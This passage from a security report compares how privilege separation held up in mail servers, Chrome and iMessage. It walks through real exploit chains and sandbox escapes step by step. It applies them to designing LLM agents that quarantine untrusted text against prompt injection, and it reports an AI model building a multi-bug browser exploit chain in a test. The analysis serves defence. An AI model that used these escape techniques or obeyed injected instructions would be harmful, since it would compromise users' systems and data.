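| 2026 | Postfix | Exim |
|---|---|---|
| May | Reads past the end of a buffer, missing overflow checks | Remote code execution without logging in, in some builds |
| July–August | Denial of service, policy bypass, local memory corruption | Two local privilege escalations |
| September | Crashes, SMTP smuggling | Memory leak and heap corruption through a hostile proxy |
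| November–December | Denial of service, information leak | Two remote memory errors in code running as root |

The most serious local bug in Postfix's July announcement could have given an attacker the postfix account, but only if the administrator had chosen contradictory logging settings. SMTP smuggling, in the September row, exploits a difference in how two servers detect the end of a message, which lets a forged second message through. *Postfix stable release 3.11.7* (Venema, 2026) also adds a warning for administrators who create a root-owned database in a directory that root does not own. Another account could exploit that arrangement to gain privileges, much as with Exim's log directory. *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Postfix* (CERT-FR, 2026) reports that the November flaws allow only denial of service and a data leak.

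Exim's May flaw affected versions 4.97 to 4.99.2 when built with the encryption library GnuTLS, according to HKCERT's *Exim Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). One of the July flaws affected every installation since version 4.88, from 2017. Servers with both flaws existed for years, so an outside attacker could in principle have used the May flaw to get in and the July flaw to gain further privileges.

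The latest two flaws are potentially worse because they need no second step. CESNET's *Exim fixes 2 vulnerabilities* reports that a stranger can send mail that makes Exim code running as root write outside its allocated memory. The developers' first fix, in November, was incomplete, and they released another on December 1. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Exim, допускающая удалённое выполнение кода* (2026) says that remote code execution as root cannot be ruled out for the first flaw.

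### How much is due to structure?

Other differences could explain part of Exim's worse record. Bernstein is an unusually careful programmer who knew of only four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases. He also wrote less code; by his own measure, qmail 1.03 had 124,540 words in 1998, while Sendmail had 232,188.

Bernstein then stopped adding features to qmail. On the news site LWN, the commenter TRS-80 (2007) complained in *Daniel Bernstein* that users had to find patches for later features such as encrypted connections. A program that never changes gains no new bugs, but new features can add them, as happened with Exim's 2019 flaw.

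Exim also has many more users, which makes it a better target. Security Affairs put its share at 59 per cent of mail servers in May 2021, with more than 3.86 million exposed to the internet. Its wide use also attracts researchers, and Qualys publicly urged others to look into Exim's code.

Postfix is a better test than qmail because it has more than 150,000 lines of code, still gains features, and has now had intense scrutiny. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, accused Bernstein of comparing qmail only with Sendmail because Postfix and Exim would have spoiled his argument. The 2026 results partly address the concern about unequal scrutiny, though nobody has published how much effort went into examining each program.

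The individual flaws are stronger evidence than the totals because they show how each server's structure affected an attack. Exim ran the command in the address as root because it delivers mail as root. A similar mistake in qmail-local would have given the attacker the recipient's account. The attack through the log directory works only if a root process writes in a directory that a less privileged account controls. Neither result depends on how popular Exim is or how skilled its developers are.

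### Bernstein's objection

Bernstein did not credit privilege separation for qmail's security record. In his retrospective, he names three ways to make software secure: fewer bugs, less code, and less *trusted* code, meaning code that could violate the user's security requirements if it misbehaved. He considers minimising privilege a distraction from all three. He argues that it may reduce the damage from some security holes but almost never closes them.

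His example from qmail is qmail-remote, the program that sends mail to other servers. If a bug in the code that reads another server's replies let an attacker take control of the qmailr account, the attacker would not have root and could not open users' files. The bug would still be a disaster, because the system's outgoing mail passes through this account and the attacker could read and change it, for instance by replacing the bank details on an invoice. Encrypting the network connections would not help, because qmail-remote handles the messages before they are encrypted. Taking away more privileges would not help either, since a program that sends mail must have access to the mail.

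Bernstein accepts isolation when a captured component cannot affect anything that the attacker did not already control. His example is a program that converts a JPEG image to a bitmap, locked in a sandbox where it can only read that one file, write the bitmap and use a limited amount of memory. An attacker who captures it with a malicious image can choose the resulting bitmap, but could have done that anyway by sending a different image. The converter's bugs therefore don't matter to security as long as the sandbox holds.

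This rule would confine each qmail-remote delivery to its own message and destination. A hostile server could then take over only the process already sending it mail. Bernstein admits that he put none of qmail's code in such a sandbox, and says qmail survived because it had very few bugs.

### What containment buys

Venema gave Postfix its architecture and safety nets because, as he writes in *Postfix stable release 3.11.6* (2026), "I knew that there were going to be mistakes." More than half of the defects fixed in that release were at least 20 years old. An attacker could have found them first at any point in those years, but the architecture limited what the attacker would have gained.

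Containment can give administrators time to install a fix, because the attacker still needs a second flaw. Administrators often need that time. In May 2020, almost a year after the Qualys advisory, half of Exim servers were still vulnerable, and an attacker could gain root on them by sending an email, without needing a second flaw.

qmail's own history also counts against Bernstein's claim that its separate identities "didn't help at all". When Qualys finally exploited the 2005 bug, those identities kept the attack from reaching root. Yet the attacker could still take over the account of almost any user and read that user's mail, which is the kind of harm he had warned about.

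The two positions define the rest of the system, the *R* in P(R | E), differently. If *R* is root, qmail's structure made a real difference, but if *R* is the mail that a compromised component handles, P(R | E) stays close to 1 no matter how few privileges the component has.

Bernstein's preferred remedy, eliminating the bugs, is not available for a language model that reads hostile text, but his test for untrusted code still applies. A quarantined model that summarises one stranger's email can pass the test, because the stranger already controlled everything the model read. The quarantined model described earlier fails because it had access to the user's private notes when it drafted a reply.

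## Chrome: web pages confined to sandboxed processes

A browser takes in more hostile material than a login or mail server does, because almost every web page contains code that runs on the user's machine. Google has divided Chrome into separate processes since its release in 2008. Google announces when it learns that attackers have exploited a flaw, so Chrome's record covers many real attacks as well as bugs with no known attacks.

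### Processes and messages

Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori*, a report on a 2025 spying campaign, outlines Chrome's design. Unprivileged *renderer* processes handle web content, including running each page's JavaScript in an engine called V8. Their sandbox leaves them little access to the rest of the system. The privileged *browser process* runs the user interface, supervises the other processes and has the powers of the user who started Chrome. An attacker who takes it over can read that user's documents and install spyware in that user's account, but does not automatically control the whole machine.

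A third kind of process handles graphics. Renderers send it drawing commands, and a component called ANGLE translates those written for WebGL, the web's 3D graphics standard, into a form the device accepts. *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* (Arntz, 2026) explains that this process has more capabilities than a renderer and sits close to the graphics drivers, yet websites control much of the data it handles. An attacker who takes over this process is still in a sandbox, but one less restrictive than a renderer's.

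The processes exchange messages through Mojo, a system built on a lower-level library called ipcz. For each service, Chrome's developers define which messages it accepts and what type each value must have. A message can carry a *handle*, an operating system token that lets its holder use a particular file, thread or other object. This interface is far larger than OpenSSH's short table of requests because web pages store data, play video and use cameras, and a renderer can do little of this without asking another process.

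Google uses the Rule of Two to decide what needs a sandbox. Code may have at most two of three risky properties: it handles untrusted input, it is written in a language that permits memory errors, such as C++, or it runs with high privileges. A C++ program that reads web data therefore has to run in a sandbox. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) acknowledges that sandboxing slows the program down. The company wants to write more components in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, so that they can run safely in the browser process without the slowdown.

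### Two bugs for one attack

Most attacks begin with a bug in the renderer. *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (Markovic, 2026) describes one that Google fixed in September 2026. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, labels each array with the kind of values it holds. Salvatore Gulizia, who reported the bug, found a way to make V8 attach the label for small whole numbers to an array of arbitrary objects. V8 then confuses numbers with memory addresses, which lets an attacker read and write the memory where JavaScript keeps its data. The attacker can then run their own code, but only inside the sandbox.

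To reach the user's files, the attacker normally needs a second bug, which may be in the browser process (reachable from the renderer through Mojo) or in the operating system's kernel. It may also be in the graphics process, but the attacker must then escape that sandbox too. Arntz notes that attackers often combine a renderer bug with a graphics bug and sometimes a kernel bug. Windows has an extra target because part of its own graphics code runs in the kernel.

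The campaign that Kaspersky analysed used the flaw CVE-2025-2783 as its second bug. It targeted media outlets, universities, government bodies and other organisations in Russia, and worked as follows:

1. The victim clicked a personalised link in an email that posed as an invitation to a forum called the Primakov Readings.
2. A script checked that a real browser had opened the page. It then agreed on an encryption key with the attackers' server and decrypted the next stage, which the attackers had hidden in requests for a JavaScript file and fonts.
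3. That stage should have been the exploit that captured the renderer. Kaspersky never obtained it.
4. The captured renderer asked Windows for a handle to its own current thread. Windows answers such requests with the number −2, a placeholder that means "the current thread" of whichever process uses it.
5. The renderer put the −2 in a type of message meant for passing handles between processes that lack permission to do so themselves, and addressed the message to itself.
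6. The browser process, which relays these messages, asked Windows to duplicate the handle. Windows now took −2 to mean the browser process's own thread and produced a real handle to it, which the browser process sent to the renderer.
7. The renderer used this handle to pause the thread, change what it would execute next and resume it. The thread then ran the attackers' code with the user's powers and installed a loader for spyware.

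This was a crossing at the interface, with the browser process as the confused deputy. The exploit got its handle without corrupting memory in the browser process, and each step looked legitimate. Hardy's remedy for confused deputies was a token that both names an object and authorises its use, as a true handle does. The value −2 resembled a handle, but its meaning depended on the caller. Chrome already rejected −1, which stands for the current process, but its developers had overlooked −2. Firefox's developers soon found a similar pattern in their own code and fixed it as CVE-2025-2857.

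The graphics process has had a comparable problem on Apple computers. PWNAI's *CVE-2026-106378* explains that the process's sandbox let it connect to WindowServer, the macOS service that manages the screen, because drawing requires that connection. The sandbox checked the name of the service but not the requests sent to it. WindowServer also accepts simulated keystrokes, so PWNAI's test code, running inside the graphics sandbox, used them to open the system's search box and launch the Calculator. An attacker could have opened a terminal and typed commands the same way, but would first have had to take control of the graphics process.

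### Exploited flaws from 2021 to 2026

The table counts the Chrome zero-days that Google has announced, excluding flaws that researchers only demonstrated at hacking contests. A flaw counts as a sandbox escape if its CVE record describes one. Flaws in V8 and other code that normally runs in a renderer count as code execution inside the sandbox.

| Year | Exploited zero-days | Code execution inside the sandbox | Sandbox escape | Other or unclear |
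|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2026, to December 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 57 | 40 | 9 | 8 |

Other counts differ slightly. Google's Project Zero, which studies zero-days, listed only 14 for 2021, though it also found two escapes. The last column holds flaws that leaked data or opened unwanted web addresses, and several whose role in an attack is unclear from their records.

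Five of the nine escapes were in graphics code, which fits Arntz's description of the graphics process as a stepping stone. Two were in Mojo, one was in the code for a storage feature, and one was in the code for embedding pages.

The 2026 figures include three V8 flaws that outside researchers reported and that the records explicitly place inside the sandbox. The first, CVE-2026-11645, was the year's fifth exploited zero-day, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*. Gulizia's was the sixth, and Google fixed the seventh five days later. Markovic (2026) notes in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* that Google had rated the seventh only medium in severity. The eighth and latest known, CVE-2026-125350, is among the unclear cases. Kovacs (2026) describes it in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited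 XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* as a use-after-free in Chrome's XML code.

The table omits a serious sandbox escape that Google fixed on November 23, because nobody is known to have exploited it. The flaw, CVE-2026-134401, is in Variations, the component that switches Chrome features on and off for groups of users. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-134401* (2026), Variations did not check input properly, which could let a malicious page run code outside the sandbox. On the day of the fix, OffSeq found no reports of attacks and no public exploit code, but warned that this did not prove users were safe. Security NEXT's *「Chrome」がアップデート* (2026) says Google had reported the flaw on August 28, so Chrome users were exposed for at least 87 days after its discovery.

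### The missing second bug

Spies who want to install software on a victim's machine have to leave the sandbox somehow, so many of the 40 attacks that used renderer bugs probably had a second stage that doesn't appear in Chrome's record. The ratio of 9 escapes to 40 renderer bugs therefore doesn't mean that attackers who capture a renderer get out of it about a fifth of the time.

One reason is that the second bug may be in another product. In August 2024, Microsoft reported that a North Korean group had used a V8 flaw, CVE-2024-7971, to take control of Chrome's renderer, and then a Windows kernel flaw, CVE-2024-38106, to escape the sandbox. The table lists the V8 flaw as code execution inside the sandbox. The kernel flaw appears only in the records for Windows, even though Chrome's sandbox relies on the kernel.

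Attackers also try to keep their exploits from researchers. In the campaign against Russian organisations, the links were personalised and soon stopped working, and by the time Kaspersky began its analysis, the malicious site redirected visitors to the real forum. Kaspersky reconstructed the attack from traces its software had recorded on victims' machines, but did not recover the renderer exploit. In general, though, the sandbox escape is harder to recover, because attackers need to send it only after the renderer exploit has worked. A researcher who visits the page with the wrong browser may never receive it.

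Attackers can also reuse a single escape in many attacks. If Google fixes the renderer bug, they can pair the same escape with a new renderer bug, and the public record then contains two renderer bugs and at most one escape.

Even when an escape is recorded, the wording may reveal little. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11056* reproduces a clear record, in which only an attacker who "had compromised the renderer process" could attempt an escape. By contrast, MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) attributes the Mojo flaw to a wrong handle "in unspecified circumstances" and does not mention the renderer. The records for several graphics flaws describe only a memory error, so nobody outside Google can tell from them whether the attackers used the flaws to escape the sandbox.

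Chrome's tally therefore cannot be used to estimate P(R | E), the probability that the rest of the system is compromised once the exposed part has been. For the well-funded groups behind these attacks, that probability may be close to 1, since they are unlikely to waste a renderer zero-day on a target without having a sandbox escape ready. The sandbox has more effect on attackers who have only one bug, and their failed attempts are the least likely to be discovered.

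### Spectre and Site Isolation

A sandbox around the renderer does little to protect a bank account that is open in that same renderer. Chrome originally allowed pages from different sites to share a process, especially when one page embedded another in a frame, and relied on code inside the renderer to keep the sites' data apart. An attacker who captured the process could bypass that code and read all the data in the process, which this report calls harm without a crossing.

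In January 2018, researchers disclosed a way to read such data without capturing the process at all. Spectre is a family of flaws in processors, which save time by guessing what a program will do next and working ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A malicious page could exploit this as follows:

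1. Its JavaScript reads valid positions in an array many times. Each time, the program checks that the position is within the array, and the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. The script then requests a position far outside the array. The processor guesses that the check will pass again and, before the check finishes, reads the byte stored there. That byte may belong to another site.
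3. Still working ahead, the processor uses the byte's value to choose one of 256 memory locations and loads it into the cache.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its work, but the chosen location stays in the cache.
5. The script times how long it takes to read each of the 256 locations. The fastest one reveals the value of the byte.

The check in step 1 is correct, so Chrome's developers had no faulty line of code to fix. They could make the attack harder, for example by giving pages less precise clocks, but they could no longer trust any check inside a process to keep secrets from code running in that process.

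Google responded with *Site Isolation*, which it had been developing before Spectre and turned on for nearly all desktop users in 2018. It reserves each renderer for pages from one site, so an embedded frame from another site runs in a different process. A site means a registered domain and its subdomains, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com may still share a renderer. Chrome also blocks certain kinds of data, such as another site's account records, from entering a renderer when a page requests them as something else, such as an image.

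The browser process also keeps its own record of which site each renderer may act for, much as OpenSSH's monitor stores the user name. If a captured renderer for one site requests another site's cookies, the browser process can refuse. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that Google has started to rewrite this component in Rust. The developers have also eliminated nearly all cases in which one of its checks failed because of missing information.

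Site Isolation brings Chrome closer to Bernstein's standard for untrusted code, under which a captured component should affect only what the attacker already controlled. An attacker who sets up a malicious site and captures its renderer gains mainly that site's data. The protection is weaker if the attacker plants the exploit on a site where the victim has an account, because that renderer legitimately holds the victim's data. The protection also depends on sites having no other way to influence one another. Chrome's built-in AI agent, which can act on web pages for the user, needs separate defences.

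In 2018, Google found that the extra processes raised Chrome's total memory use on desktop computers by about 10 to 13 per cent. Phones have less memory, and Google judged that full isolation would use too much of it, so in 2019 it introduced a reduced form on Android. That version ran only on phones with at least 2 gigabytes of memory, isolated only sites where users log in with a password, and raised memory use by 3 to 5 per cent. Google later extended it to some other sites, including those where users log in through an outside provider.

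On such a phone, a news site could therefore share a process with several other sites. Google protected the sites where a leak would do the most harm and left the rest to rely on checks that Spectre can defeat.

The code that enforces isolation can itself contain flaws. Averlon describes a missing input check in Site Isolation on Windows that could let a compromised renderer escape the sandbox. Google rated the flaw medium, although it scored 9.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Google's October 2026 release also fixed a use-after-free in the same component. Dividing a program further requires more privileged code to manage the division, and attackers can target that code too.

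### What Google pays for an escape

Google pays researchers who report flaws, and the rewards give a rough idea of how hard each kind is to find and exploit. Under its August 2024 schedule, a researcher could earn up to $55,000 for showing code execution in a sandboxed process and up to $250,000 for showing it in one without a sandbox. In 2025, Google paid the full $250,000 for CVE-2025-4609, another flaw in the way Mojo's ipcz library passes handles. A researcher found it within weeks of the fix for the exploited −2 bug, which suggests that the first discovery had drawn attention to this part of the interface.

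Individual payments vary much more than the schedule suggests. Three of the V8 flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 allowed code execution inside the sandbox, yet Google paid $55,000 for the one it fixed in June, $1,000 for Gulizia's and $2,500 for the next. Differences in how complete the reports were may explain part of the gap, since Google's schedule lists far higher rewards for a working exploit than for evidence of a memory error. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for August 25 lists $25,000 for a critical use-after-free in ANGLE, and Google paid $10,000 for the Site Isolation bug in October.

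AI has also changed what a bug report is worth. By March 2026, Google had received more reports than in the whole of 2025, and it revised its reward programme to favour those that add to what its own tools find. A falling reward may now mean that a kind of bug has become easy to find, or only that Google expects to find it itself. The ranking of the maximum rewards is more informative than any single payment, and the maximum for a sandbox escape is well above that for a renderer bug.

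### AI on both sides of the sandbox

In early 2026, Google built a system that uses its Gemini models to search Chrome's code for vulnerabilities. One of the first it found was a sandbox escape that human reviewers and automated tools had missed for more than 13 years. A captured renderer could use it to make the browser process read local files, another example of the confused deputy problem.

The developers then gave the models Chrome's full history of changes and CVEs, along with files that explain its trust boundaries. A second model reviews what the first one finds. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. By late July, the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

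Outside companies are also finding bugs in Chrome with AI. In its notes for November 17, Google credits Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by the AI model Claude, with finding two critical memory errors, one of them in graphics code. In the October notes, it credits OpenAI's Codex Security with finding another in the code for video calls. Chrome's updates have continued to be large, and the December 1 update contained 229 security fixes, 21 of them for critical flaws.

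After finding bugs, an attacker must still turn them into exploits and chain them together. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had done this in a test, writing an exploit for an unnamed web browser that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. Such chains used to require a skilled team, and much of the sandbox's value came from how hard they were to build.

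Attackers are known to have exploited eight Chrome zero-days in 2025 and eight in 2026 up to early December, although Google fixed many times more flaws in 2026. Defenders may have found most of the new bugs first, and some attacks may remain undetected. Google has published almost nothing about how attackers used the 2026 zero-days, so there is no way to tell whether AI helped them.

Chrome's security now depends heavily on how fast fixes reach users. Its source code is public, so attackers can study a fix as soon as developers add it, often weeks before most users receive it. In July, Google wrote that it takes one to two days to assess and fix a flaw, then test and release the fix, and that waiting for users to restart the browser can add significantly to the risk. Google fixed one V8 flaw exploited in 2026, CVE-2026-3910, about two days after reporting it internally in March. The three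 that outside researchers reported took 30 to 42 days to fix, which gave attackers time to find the same flaws or learn of them.

Google is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to update Chrome without a full restart. The second project depends on renderers and the graphics process being separate from the browser process, so that Chrome could replace them one at a time with corrected versions while the user keeps working.

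Google also hopes to remove whole classes of memory error. One of its tools is meant to neutralise up to 90 per cent of use-after-free bugs in the main thread of the graphics process, with some loss of speed. If that works, attackers will lose many of the bugs they have used to escape the renderer. It would not have prevented the −2 handle flaw, because the browser process carried out the request without any memory error. To prevent flaws of that kind, developers have to work out what each message a renderer can send could mean if the renderer is hostile.

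## iMessage: a sandboxed reader for incoming messages

An iPhone starts processing an iMessage as soon as it arrives, whereas a browser loads a page only after its user opens it. Anyone who knows the owner's phone number or email address can send an iMessage. An attack that works at this stage is called *zero-click* because the victim does nothing. Since iOS 14, released in 2020, Apple has given most of this initial processing to *BlastDoor*, a tightly sandboxed process that parses incoming messages and returns structured results. BlastDoor is much like a quarantined model, which also reads what strangers send and has almost no power to act on it.

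### Attacks before BlastDoor

Groß (2020), of Google's Project Zero, showed that an attacker who knew only someone's Apple ID could take control of an iPhone running iOS 12.4 within minutes. Groß and Beer (2022) explain the attack in *A Brief History of iMessage Exploitation*. An iMessage can carry serialised objects, which are data structures converted into bytes. The phone's code for rebuilding these objects was complex and had memory errors, and iOS ran it on one field of the message in SpringBoard, a process with no sandbox.

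The attacker also had to find the system's code in memory, because iOS loads it at a random address each time the phone starts. To do this, the attacker sent a message that made the phone read from a chosen address. The phone sent a delivery receipt if the address was valid, but if it wasn't, the process crashed and no receipt came. The attacker could halve the search range with each message and locate the code in 20 to 30 messages.

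Spies used similar attacks to hack 36 phones belonging to Al Jazeera staff in July and August 2020, according to *The Great iPwn* (2020) by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware. The attackers were government customers of NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware. Logs from an infected phone pointed to imagent, the background process that then parsed messages. Citizen Lab named the exploit KISMET and did not believe it worked on iOS 14.

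### What BlastDoor reads and returns

Groß (2021) traced a message through iOS 14, which divides the work among at least seven processes:

1. One process receives the message from Apple's servers and another decrypts it.
2. imagent receives the decrypted bytes and passes them almost immediately to BlastDoor.
3. BlastDoor decompresses and decodes them, checks that each field has the right type, and parses any formatted text.
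4. BlastDoor returns a record with typed fields, such as the plain text, the participants' addresses and the positions of any formatting.
5. If the message includes a link preview, another process downloads the data for it, and BlastDoor unpacks that too.
6. A further process stores the message and notifies the user, and imagent sends the delivery receipt.

According to a comment in its sandbox rules, BlastDoor was meant to be "as close to compute-only as possible". In the version Groß examined, it had no outbound network access, could touch almost no files and could contact only five system services. It could not use hardware drivers, which have historically been a major source of vulnerabilities. Its system-call filter still only logged the calls it was meant to block. Apple wrote BlastDoor's main logic in Swift, a language that prevents most memory errors, but the process still relied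 on older C and Objective-C code to parse XML and rebuild serialised objects.

The new structure also defeated the receipt trick, because a malicious message now crashes BlastDoor while imagent still sends the receipt. iOS 14 moves the system code to a new address after a suspicious crash. It also makes BlastDoor wait longer after each crash before restarting, up to 20 minutes, where an attacker could previously try again every ten seconds.

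Unlike a quarantined model, BlastDoor passes the sender's full text to imagent, which is safe because imagent only stores the text and forwards it for display. A privileged language model might obey instructions in that text, so Willison's controller must never show it to the model.

### FORCEDENTRY: a PDF disguised as a GIF

Citizen Lab (2021) found the next NSO exploit, FORCEDENTRY, on a Saudi activist's phone. NSO's customers had been using it since at least February 2021, about five months after Apple released iOS 14.

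Attackers got around BlastDoor through a cosmetic feature that made animated GIFs loop endlessly in chats. Making a GIF loop requires changing only one byte in the file. Before displaying a message, iMessage passed any attachment with a name ending in .gif to a process called IMTranscoderAgent, which ran outside BlastDoor in a looser sandbox. Beer and Groß (2021) found that the function meant to make this change decoded the whole image and drew it again, despite having "copy" in its name. The image library also detected the file's format from its contents, regardless of its name. Strangers could therefore reach the code for more than 20 image formats, probably hundreds of thousands of lines.

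NSO's file was really a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a 1990s compression format for scanned documents. A sum in the JBIG2 decoder overflowed a 32-bit number, so the decoder reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The attackers then needed to calculate memory addresses on the phone, but an image file cannot normally run a program. JBIG2 can combine pixels using logical operations such as AND and XOR, so the attackers arranged more than 70,000 drawing commands into a small simulated computer, which searched the phone's memory and started the second stage.

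That stage had to get out of IMTranscoderAgent's own sandbox. As Beer and Groß (2022) describe, it did so through CommCenter, a process that handles the phone's mobile service and accepts requests from IMTranscoderAgent:

1. One of these requests includes a subscriber's identity. Apple's developers had declared the identity's type as NSObject, the general type from which nearly all others descend, so CommCenter would rebuild almost any object sent in its place.
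2. The attackers wanted CommCenter to run a *predicate*, a search condition that can also call other functions and so works as a script. iOS blocks the evaluation of a predicate received this way until some other code approves it.
3. The attackers first sent an object representing a synthetic voice. To rebuild it, CommCenter loaded a speech library, which brought in several others, including one for prototyping tools.
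4. They then sent an object defined in the prototyping library, with the predicate inside. The library's code approved the predicate and evaluated it.
5. The script, now running with CommCenter's powers, downloaded the next part of the attack.

No step in this escape corrupted memory. As with Chrome's −2 handle, the privileged process carried out a request whose full meaning its developers had not foreseen. OpenSSH's monitor also accepts requests from a process that may be hostile, but each has a narrow form that a reviewer can check. Apple's developers had to list the requests CommCenter accepted, but one loosely typed value let a request reach far more code than anyone could review. Beer and Groß recommend allowing a much narrower set of objects across such boundaries.

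Apple fixed the problems in stages. iOS 14.8 fixed the JBIG2 bug on September 13, 2021. A week later, iOS 15.0 moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor, and in October iOS 14.8.1 reduced the number of formats that IMTranscoderAgent would decode on phones still running iOS 14. iOS 15.1 then sharply limited what scripts inside predicates could do. Moving the decoding did the most to block the initial attack, because fixing JBIG2 alone would have let strangers try all the other formats.

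### Entry through HomeKit and Find My

Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) documents three more NSO exploits, all from 2022. At least two appear to have attacked another iPhone service before iMessage.

The best documented, PWNYOURHOME, first sent malformed data to homed, the process behind HomeKit, Apple's software for controlling household devices. It worked even on phones whose owners had never set up HomeKit. The phone then downloaded images through iMessage, and these crashed BlastDoor. FINDMYPWN seems to have followed the same pattern, starting with the process behind Find My, Apple's service for locating devices and people. The exploit's victims included two staff members of Centro PRODH, a Mexican human rights organisation. The third exploit, LATENTIMAGE, left traces on only one phone and may also have involved Find My.

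HomeKit probably helped the attackers by revealing memory addresses. Much of iOS's system code normally sits at the same address in every process, so a leak from homed would also reveal where that code is in BlastDoor. Apple responded in iOS 16.3.1 by making HomeKit reject certain messages unless they come from a plausible source. The attackers did escape BlastDoor's sandbox, since the phones ended up running Pegasus, but how they did so is unknown.

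Citizen Lab advises developers to treat everything an attacker can reach through one identifier, such as a phone number, as a single attack surface. Apple had added a sandboxed reader for incoming iMessages, but an attacker could also reach homed through the same Apple ID.

### BLASTPASS: an attack inside BlastDoor

In September 2023, Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* disclosed an attack on an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. NSO's exploit could infect a phone even if it ran iOS 16.6, the latest version at the time. The malicious images came inside a pass for Apple Wallet, the app that holds boarding passes and tickets. An early outside analysis suggested that putting the images in a pass had let them bypass BlastDoor and reach a process with no sandbox.

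*An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) found that the explanation did not fit the samples and crash logs. BlastDoor had parsed the pass and its images, and the attackers' code had run inside BlastDoor. The pass contained the correct memory addresses for BlastDoor on the victim's phone, so the attackers must have learned them beforehand. Beer thinks they very likely learned them through HomeKit, as they probably had in PWNYOURHOME.

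The main bug was in the decoder for the WebP image format. It let the attackers write four bytes, with almost no control over their value, at a fixed distance beyond a buffer. Decoding then stopped, so a single image could do nothing more. But a pass contains several images, and BlastDoor decodes them one after another. The attackers used the WebP image to damage the phone's record of which memory was in use, then used a TIFF image to exploit the damage. Both files had names ending in .png. The pass lacked several required files, and Apple's ordinary code for displaying passes rejected it, but BlastDoor accepted it.

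The attackers' code next took over the channel through which imagent sends messages to BlastDoor. It read up to 100 incoming requests, checking for an iMessage containing the key to decrypt the next stage. Beer never recovered that message. The encrypted stage very likely contained the sandbox escape, which could have targeted a system service or the kernel.

Once the attackers had taken over the channel, they could read or alter other people's messages without leaving the sandbox. Bernstein had the same worry about the program that sends qmail's outgoing mail. Apple's *BlastDoor for Messages and IDS* describes running separate instances of BlastDoor for known and unknown senders, which partly addresses the problem. A stranger who takes over one instance should then be unable to reach messages from the owner's contacts.

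There was also a way around BlastDoor. In late 2024, Beer received crash logs from two phones that attackers had targeted in November 2023, two months after Apple fixed the WebP bug. On those phones, the Messages app itself had run the WebP decoder outside BlastDoor while preparing a preview of a pass.

### Operation Triangulation

Another campaign reached iPhones through iMessage before Apple fixed the bugs behind BLASTPASS. Kaspersky found it in early 2023 on its own staff's phones in Moscow. The attackers sent a .watchface file, a format for Apple Watch designs, and deleted it after the infection. Kaspersky's researchers eventually captured one by altering a few bytes of the encrypted file as it downloaded. This prevented the phone from processing and deleting the attachment, so its decryption key remained in the message database.

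According to Security Affairs' *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*, the file exploited an undocumented font instruction from the early 1990s and worked on iOS versions up to 16.2. iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones* adds that the attackers then exploited a flaw in how the kernel maps memory. Kaspersky's account does not identify the process that parsed the attachment, so it is unclear whether the attackers took control of BlastDoor or avoided it. Either way, control of the kernel would have defeated the sandbox.

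### Coverage and strength

| Attack | First process hit | Role of BlastDoor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISMET, 2020 | imagent | Not yet introduced | Boundary missing |
| FORCEDENTRY, 2021 | IMTranscoderAgent | Avoided | Boundary missing, then crossed at the interface with CommCenter |
| LATENTIMAGE, 2022 | Unknown, possibly Find My | Unknown | Too few traces to place |
| FINDMYPWN, 2022 | Find My | Probably captured second | Crossed, route unknown |
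| PWNYOURHOME, 2022 | homed | Captured second | Crossed, route unknown |
| Triangulation, found in 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Layer underneath broken |
| BLASTPASS, 2023 | Probably HomeKit | Captured, probably second; avoided in two later attempts | Crossed, route unknown |

Let *E* be the event that an attacker compromises BlastDoor. FORCEDENTRY belongs to the second term of the earlier formula, P(not E) × P(R | not E), because it compromised the rest of the phone while BlastDoor was intact. A stronger sandbox lowers only P(R | E). Suppose an attack through BlastDoor succeeds once in 100 attempts and an attack through an unguarded path succeeds once in two. An attacker who knows both paths will take the second, so making BlastDoor ten times stronger won't change the attacker's one-in-two chance of success.

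Unguarded paths are hard to find by reading code. The request to make a GIF loop passed through 20 nested function calls, from iMessage through two of Apple's graphics libraries to a JBIG2 decoder written for another program. Groß and Beer conclude that it can be hard even to tell which process a piece of code will run in. An agent could have similar gaps if its developers send each email's body to the quarantined model but let the privileged model read subject lines, attachment names or error messages that quote the email, all of which can contain instructions written by strangers.

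Each new input handled by the sandboxed reader to close a gap also adds parsing code that attackers could target. Two years after Apple moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor, NSO compromised BlastDoor through its image decoders. By then the sandbox also allowed access to some graphics drivers, although its 2021 rules had blocked all drivers. Apple plausibly made this change for image processing, and it gave an attacker who controlled BlastDoor another possible way out of the sandbox.

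Beer argues that sandboxing lengthens an attack without necessarily reducing the amount of code that strangers can reach, and that Apple should prioritize reducing that amount. Stricter limits on image metadata would have helped against BLASTPASS, because the attackers used 5.5 megabytes of it to arrange the phone's memory. Apple's optional Lockdown Mode trades some convenience for greater protection. Apple confirmed that the mode blocks BLASTPASS, and as of April 2023 Citizen Lab had seen no successful PWNYOURHOME attack on a phone that used it.

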